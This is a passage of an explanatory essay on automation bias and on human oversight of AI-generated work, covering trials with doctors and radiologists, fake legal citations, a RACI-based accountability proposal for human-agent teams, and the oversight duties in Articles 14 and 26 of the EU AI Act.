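A second experiment tested whether training helps. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. If these are averages over all six cases and the errors affected only three, the drop on those three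 was about 23 points. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of the doctors in both groups chose to, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

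The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies in which people relied too much on automated advice and four in which they didn't. Many of the nine tested online workers with no stake in the task, while all four of the others tested experts on tasks that resembled their own work. Professionals may therefore check more carefully when a real patient or client depends on the result, although the lawyers in both court cases had real clients.

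Whether a reviewer looks things up also depends on how reliable it thinks the source is. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers, apparently language models themselves, reviewed business briefs from a drafter that made an error 30% of the time. Reviewers that knew the true rate looked things up in all 40 reviews and let no wrong figure through. Reviewers told the rate was 3% looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of their briefs reached the client with a wrong figure. Throughout the experiment, every reviewer that opened a line exposing the error corrected it. Similarly, two capable lawyers at K&L Gates didn't check the outline because they had years of good experience with the partner who sent it.

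### A named checker for every handoff

*Lacey* could have ended differently if one person had known that checking the outline's citations was their job. Ronanki (2025), in *Facilitating Trustworthy Human-Agent Collaboration in LLM-based Multi-Agent System oriented Software Engineering*, proposes a way to arrange this for teams of people and agents. It adapts the RACI matrix, a planning table that gives each participant in a task one of four parts:

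- **Responsible:** does the work
- **Accountable:** delegates the work and validates the result before anyone marks the task as complete
- **Consulted:** gives advice
- **Informed:** receives updates

The main constraint is that every task an agent is responsible for must have at least one human accountable for it. In Ronanki's example, an agent writes descriptions of what a program's users need, and a business analyst has to verify them before a second agent turns them into a list of tasks. The product owner then verifies the list before a third agent plans the schedule. Having a human check the work at every handoff gives an error less chance to spread.

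Ronanki presents the proposal as work in progress and hasn't tested it. Its requirement of "at least one" accountable human also seems too weak after *Lacey*, where any of three lawyers could have done the check but each left it to another. Naming exactly one person for each handoff would be safer. A doctor can't approve every message between agents that finish a letter in 41 seconds, so a hospital would have to limit approval to the most important handoffs, such as the one that passes on the kidney test.

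Naming someone in a table can also make that person a crumple zone. If the hospital made the doctor accountable for all three handoffs without giving her fewer letters to check, it would have a clearer record of whom to blame, but its checks would be no better.

### Marking what nobody has checked

The associate at K&L Gates verified his own cases, but once they were in the brief beside the outline's cases, a reader couldn't tell which were his. Some courts now require lawyers to disclose AI-generated text. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania began requiring them to identify the AI-generated parts of a document, name the tools and certify that they had checked all citations, as *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In as Fake Citations Persist* reports. Such disclosure helps the court, but the two firms needed the same information five days before the brief was filed, when one sent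 the outline to the other.

Marking text as unchecked would be more useful than marking it as AI-generated, because people also copy citations wrongly, and AI-generated text is fine to use once somebody has verified it. Every citation could start out labelled as unchecked and keep that label until a named person had opened the source. If people had to add the label themselves, anything they forgot to label would look as though it had been checked. In the discharge letter, the figure of 62 would have reached the doctor with a note that nobody had compared it with the latest laboratory result.

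### Checking before it is too late

A firm can easily withdraw an outline or correct a draft, but a judge may rely on a brief soon after it arrives. Wilner wrote that the false citations had at first persuaded him and had nearly ended up in a court order. The best place for a compulsory check is therefore just before a step that is hard to undo, such as when a firm files a brief, a hospital sends a letter to the family doctor, or a bank pays out a loan.

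Butler Snow told the court that it would confirm that every citation was real, accurate and relevant before filing. It also hired another firm to examine more than 2,400 citations in the lawyers' earlier filings, and that firm found no more invented ones. This was a much better response than replacing only the two citations that the judge had noticed.

Ordinary software could confirm that each cited case exists, but a person would still have to judge whether the case supports the argument. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), which presents a multi-agent literature-review system with compulsory human checkpoints, cites evidence that people rely less on wrong AI advice when the software makes them think before accepting it, though they also like such software less. A hospital could, for example, make a doctor open the laboratory report by requiring her to enter the date of the latest kidney test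 before the "sign" button works, though she would probably find this annoying.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, from the same dates as the logging duties. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, overriding their output and stopping them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) quotes the article's further condition that the person in charge be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output. The trial in Pakistan suggests that awareness alone won't help much, since its doctors had just spent 20 hours learning about AI and its errors.

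*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "on the loop", who watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and one "over the loop", who sets goals and reviews overall results. All three arrangements come from systems in which a program gives a person one output. In a team of agents, an error may pass through several handoffs before a person sees anything.

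Under Article 26 of the Act, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Ronanki is therefore too generous in treating an accountable human who validates the output as enough to avoid a conflict with the Act. Article 26 doesn't mention time, but a hospital could hardly argue that it had supported a doctor who had three minutes for a ten-minute check. The hospital could work out how many letters a doctor can properly review in an hour and stop the agents from producing more.
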